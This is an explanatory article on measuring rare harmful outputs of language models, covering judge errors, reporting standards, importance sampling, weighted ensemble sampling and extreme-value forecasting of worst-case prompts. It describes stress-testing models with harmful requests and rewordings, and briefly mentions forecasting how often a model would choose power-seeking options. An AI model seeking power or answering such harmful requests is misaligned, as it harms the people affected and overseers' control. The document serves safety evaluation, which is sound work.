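Judges can also be inconsistent. Larsen found that the Claude 3.5 Haiku judge gave different labels to pairs of answers with identical text in 0.44% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen2.5 7B. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Lowering the temperature makes more sense for a judge than for the model being tested, because the test isn't meant to measure how the judge behaves in a product. A lower temperature would make the verdicts more consistent, though the judge could also repeat the same mistake every time.

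Consistent mistakes by a judge can distort comparisons between models. In the comparison of two judges described earlier, Beyer and colleagues found that the judge from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, generally gave lower attack success rates than HarmBench's. The difference varied a lot across ten attacks and 25 models, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks. Because the difference was uneven, the choice of judge could move a model up or down a ranking.

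Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. They read the automatic scores off a chart, so those figures are approximate.

| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers according to the automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Safe answers according to people | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

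The automatic judge underestimated both models' safety, but its error was more than twice as large for Claude. This imbalance made a small, uncertain difference between the models look highly significant. More sampling would not have corrected the error, and would have made the wrong result look even more certain.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 verdicts by hand for each new attack or defence. This is a good way to find large errors like the one in the table, but it can't rule out small ones, because even 100 correct verdicts leave open an error rate of up to 3%. For a test with many answers per prompt, a person should also check every flagged answer. In a run of 20,000 answers, a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 200, which is a manageable number to read.

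Finding missed harm takes more work, because the tester has to read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If the tester reads 300 and finds none harmful, at most about 1% of the unflagged answers are harmful. That is enough for a model with a measured harm rate of 5%, but to support a claimed rate of 0.1%, the tester would have to read about 3,000.

### What a report should state

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as essentially a question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" When a product samples from the model, the answer can differ between attempts, so a report also has to include how often the model did the right thing.

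Anthropic also explains that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests, and it warns that the claim is only as sound as those tests. The claim would be easier to assess if it included the uncertainty in the difference between the two models' scores.

A Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets a similar general standard, which is that readers should get enough information to understand and trust the results. For a test of sampled answers, that would include:

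- the exact model, system prompt, temperature, top-p and length limit, and whether they match the product's;
- how the testers chose the prompts, and how many answers they sampled for each;
- the average harm rate with a confidence interval, or an upper bound if there were no harmful answers;
- the at-least-once rate for a stated number of attempts, if retries matter;
- how often the judge wrongly flags safe answers and misses harmful ones, and how many verdicts people checked.

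It should also include the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect harm score. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to count both harm and unnecessary refusals as failures.

For the example with 200 prompts, a short version might read: "We sampled ten answers to each of 200 randomly chosen prompts, using the product's settings. We checked every flagged answer by hand and found that 5.0% of all answers were harmful (95% confidence interval 2.8–7.2%). The estimated chance of at least one harmful answer in five attempts was 9.7%. We also read 300 unflagged answers and found none harmful, so harmful answers we missed could raise the 5.0% figure by up to about one percentage point."

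## Estimating harms too rare to observe by ordinary sampling

If one answer in a million is harmful, a product that gives 100 million answers a day will give about 100 harmful ones. A test of 10,000 sampled answers would find none of them harmful 99% of the time. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after such a result is 0.03%, which would still allow 30,000 a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so the largest products could produce thousands of one-in-a-million failures daily.

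To estimate a rate p to within about 10%, a tester needs roughly 100/p answers, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 100 billion for a rate of one in a billion. Replaying real conversations doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI's method can't measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages.

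Harm can be rare because harmful answers are rare or because the prompts that produce them are rare. A million users might each ask something with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or one of them might ask something that always gets one. Importance sampling, as used below, estimates the probability of rare answers by sampling them more often and then correcting the estimate for the higher rate. Extrapolation estimates the harm from rare prompts by measuring how close ordinary prompts come to producing a harmful answer and projecting the trend.

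### Sampling from a less safe model

In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that often answers harmfully. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the tested model was to give it. For n answers to one prompt,

estimated harm rate = (1/n) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels answer x harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability of the whole answer under the tested model, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. For the estimate to apply to a product, p(x) has to be computed with that product's temperature and top-p.

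Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal answers harmfully half the time. If the proposal makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A thousand draws from the proposal would include about 500 harmful answers, so the estimate would be about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error would be about 3% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 10 million answers to be as precise.

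The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. Researchers usually make the proposal by altering the tested model to refuse less often, changing as little else as they can.

### Rare harm in models that look safe

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026) tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without disguising them. Each model gave one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

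| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored the same under greedy decoding. With only a few sampled answers per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests, but after about 1,000 answers per request, Qwen did.

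These figures depend heavily on the judge. Even if every answer from Llama-3.1-8B were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 7,400 would produce the 74% figure. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged that model's answers less often than this, but the last column could still overstate the harm considerably.

With importance sampling, 1,000 draws per request generally agreed with the 10,000 plain samples. The paper reports that savings were 10 to 20 times overall and that 500 draws are enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

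The savings are far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving in the idealised example, where the proposal is more even than real ones are. A reference sample of 10,000 answers also can't verify estimates for events much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The main comparison left out requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample, so the paper's smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, have no independent check.

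Small changes in wording had very large effects on estimated harm rates. The researchers had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewrite. The 28% figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so it overstates the effect of an average rewording. But a tester who had shown that the original wording was extremely safe would have learned very little about the model's responses to other phrasings.

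### How an estimate can collapse

Importance sampling fails when the proposal produces some harmful answers often but rarely produces others, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. For example, a model might give two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The proposal might give the first kind in half of its draws but the second in only one in a million.

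A run of 1,000 draws will almost always miss the second kind of harmful answer and give an estimate of half the true rate. The estimated error will be only about 3%, because all the harmful answers in the sample have equal weights. About one run in 1,000 will include an answer of the second kind, whose weight of 50 will raise the estimate to roughly 500 times the true rate. Averaging the estimates over many runs would still give the correct rate.

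Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good proposal. In terms of the relative standard error, it is

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × n)

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different harmful answers. D is zero in the idealised example and about 125,000 in the example with two kinds of answer, where the true standard error is about 16 times the harm rate.

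Long answers make D hard to control, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the tested model gives each of 100 tokens a probability just 10% higher than the proposal does, the weight is nearly 14,000. Testers often check a run by measuring how much the weights vary, but that check covers only the answers they drew, so it can give an excellent result even when the proposal misses most of the harm.

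The September 2026 paper trains a proposal to make the target event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers tested it on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could calculate the true rates. The model computes the target token's probability at each step of an ordinary answer, even when the decoder picks another token, and adding up these probabilities gives accurate estimates of rates as low as one in a billion. No such shortcut exists for estimating how often a model's answers would help a criminal.

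For tokens with a rate between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in GPT-2's 50-token texts, about 1,100 draws were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million draws. Even including the computation used to train the proposal distribution, the average saving in computation was more than 800-fold. A factor of ten is a loose standard, since a true rate of one in 10 million could be estimated as one in a million.

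The method was less efficient than plain sampling for more common events. For a sequence of three ordinary words with a rate of 0.26%, it used about 59 times as much computation. Among events that required three words in any order, the saving was only 11-fold for the rarest, which had a rate of about 4 in a million. The method also needed about four times as many draws with Gemma as with GPT-2 in a comparable test on 10-token texts. Harmful answers are usually much longer, and a model can word them in many more ways, so the 800-fold figure may not apply to them.

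Yang and colleagues did not run the April method on their events. They point out that it needs examples of harmful answers to build and tune the proposal, and that such examples are scarce when the harm is very rare. They tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly alters a text and keeps promising versions. Dorman's method found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computation than Yang's method used.

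### Sampling only from the original model

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues avoided the proposal by using weighted ensemble sampling, which starts many answers with the original model and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, copies answers in sparse but promising groups, and drops some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total stays the same.

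Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them seem more likely than the rest to turn harmful. The tester can generate 500 continuations from each group, giving each continuation a weight of 0.00002 in the likelier group and 0.00198 in the other, so that the groups' total weights stay at 0.01 and 0.99. The estimated harm rate is the sum of the weights of the finished answers that are harmful. This estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

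In a test with a very small story-writing model, the best reported versions for one prompt needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that grouped answers only by the judge's score for the unfinished text needed about 2.6 times as many. The paper reports that the best versions' average estimates were within about 4% of the true rate, compared with 35% for the April method. But its estimate of the true rate, 1.24 in 100,000, comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples and has a standard error of about 28%, so this comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

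Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT, running each method five times with 1,024 samples. The last column below, calculated from the reference rate, shows the error to expect from the same total number of plain samples.

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 plain samples | April method | Weighted ensemble | Expected error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% (31% too low) | 2.23% (14% too low) | 9% |
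| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% (44% too low) | 3.19% (16% too low) | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% (129% too high) | 0.31% (26% too high) | 28% |

The new method did better than the April one in all three rows. But these harms are common enough for plain sampling to work well, and plain sampling would probably have done better than either method in the first two rows. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how the methods perform at rates of one in a million.

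The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Rescoring the April method's saved samples gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The better versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate. A company that expects to widen its safety policy could therefore save its weighted-ensemble samples and judge them again under the new policy.

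### Forecasting the worst prompt

None of these methods helps if the harm comes from a prompt that isn't in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, try to predict the harm rate of the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the future prompts.
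2. Measure each prompt's harm rate, p, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p does.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of future prompts, and convert the score there back into a harm rate.

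The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches one of a few standard shapes, and the method assumes it is the Gumbel distribution.

In the invented example below, a tester has 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in prompts. The last two rows are forecasts.

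| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A tester who sampled each of the 1,000 prompts once might well see no harmful answers. But the forecast is that the worst prompt out of 100,000 would get a harmful answer about one time in five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 future prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so the forecasts that missed must have been very far off. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 future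 ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, was too low 72% of the time. The scores of typical prompts are apparently poor predictors of the highest scores, which is a good reason to fit only the top ten.

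To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so this probability can be far below the real harm rate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the test required at least a million answers.

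### Why forecasts can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others, even though the second set was only about eight times as large.

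The forecast depends on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the tail stays close to a straight line well beyond the test data. If it bends, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The second is that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about ten of them. When the test misses that kind, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast will usually be too low.

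Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The method is promising for failures that developers already know how to score, but it can't make forecasts reliable for failures that the score doesn't measure.

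### Access, judges and prompts

Importance sampling requires the token probabilities of both models, and in practice the April and September methods also require the tested model's weights. Outsiders can therefore use them on open models but not on the newest Claude or Gemini models. Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't need token probabilities, but the tester must be able to pause an answer and continue it several times. Its better versions also use the model's internal activity. Extrapolation can work through an ordinary interface if the tester samples each prompt many times, though it takes much less computation with token probabilities.

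The judge's mistakes affect all three methods. If the true rate is one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 inflates the estimate about a hundredfold. Importance sampling makes the flagged answers easier to check. In the idealised example, a person could read all 500 and discard the false alarms, whereas plain sampling would need 10 million answers to find about 1,000 harmful ones. If the judge doesn't recognise a kind of harm, all three methods will count it as zero.

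Importance sampling and the weighted ensemble estimate the harm rates of particular prompts, so they require no assumption about what people will ask later. Extrapolation assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on prompts from a different source, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

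The two approaches can work together. The April paper used importance sampling to estimate harm rates for 30% of its 7,725 rewritten requests, then successfully predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and the random split would have put versions of the same request in both sets.

### What a greedy run can contribute

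A greedy run can help estimate rare harms when the uncertainty is about which prompts a model will receive, though not when estimating a small harm rate for a single prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often random prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. They use greedy decoding throughout so that all the randomness comes from the prompts.

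Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten gives an answer over 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those gives over 2,000, and one in ten of those gives over 4,000, the chance of an answer over 4,000 tokens is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method looks for new prompts near the ones that have come closest to the rare event. It needed as few as 200 answers in some tests, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

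This method needs intermediate levels, which length naturally has. A greedy safety test that only returns "harmful" or "safe" would need a graded score to use it. The prompts are also random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their results don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in a deployed product.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also study greedy decoding with random inputs. They estimate how often a chosen token becomes a small model's top choice, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that search for suitable inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. The best method in their comparison depended on how the scoring weighted different errors. One that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether to release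 a model might reasonably prefer that method, even though it would raise more false alarms.

Token probabilities give far more information for extrapolation than the greedy verdicts based on them. Jones and colleagues also asked a model two-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts to test whether it would choose options such as seeking power. They counted a failure when the bad option had a probability above 50%, which is when greedy decoding would pick it. In test sets with no failures, every greedy verdict would have been "safe", leaving nothing to extrapolate from. Using the probabilities from those sets, they forecast how common failures would be among all the system prompts, with an average error of about a factor of 11.
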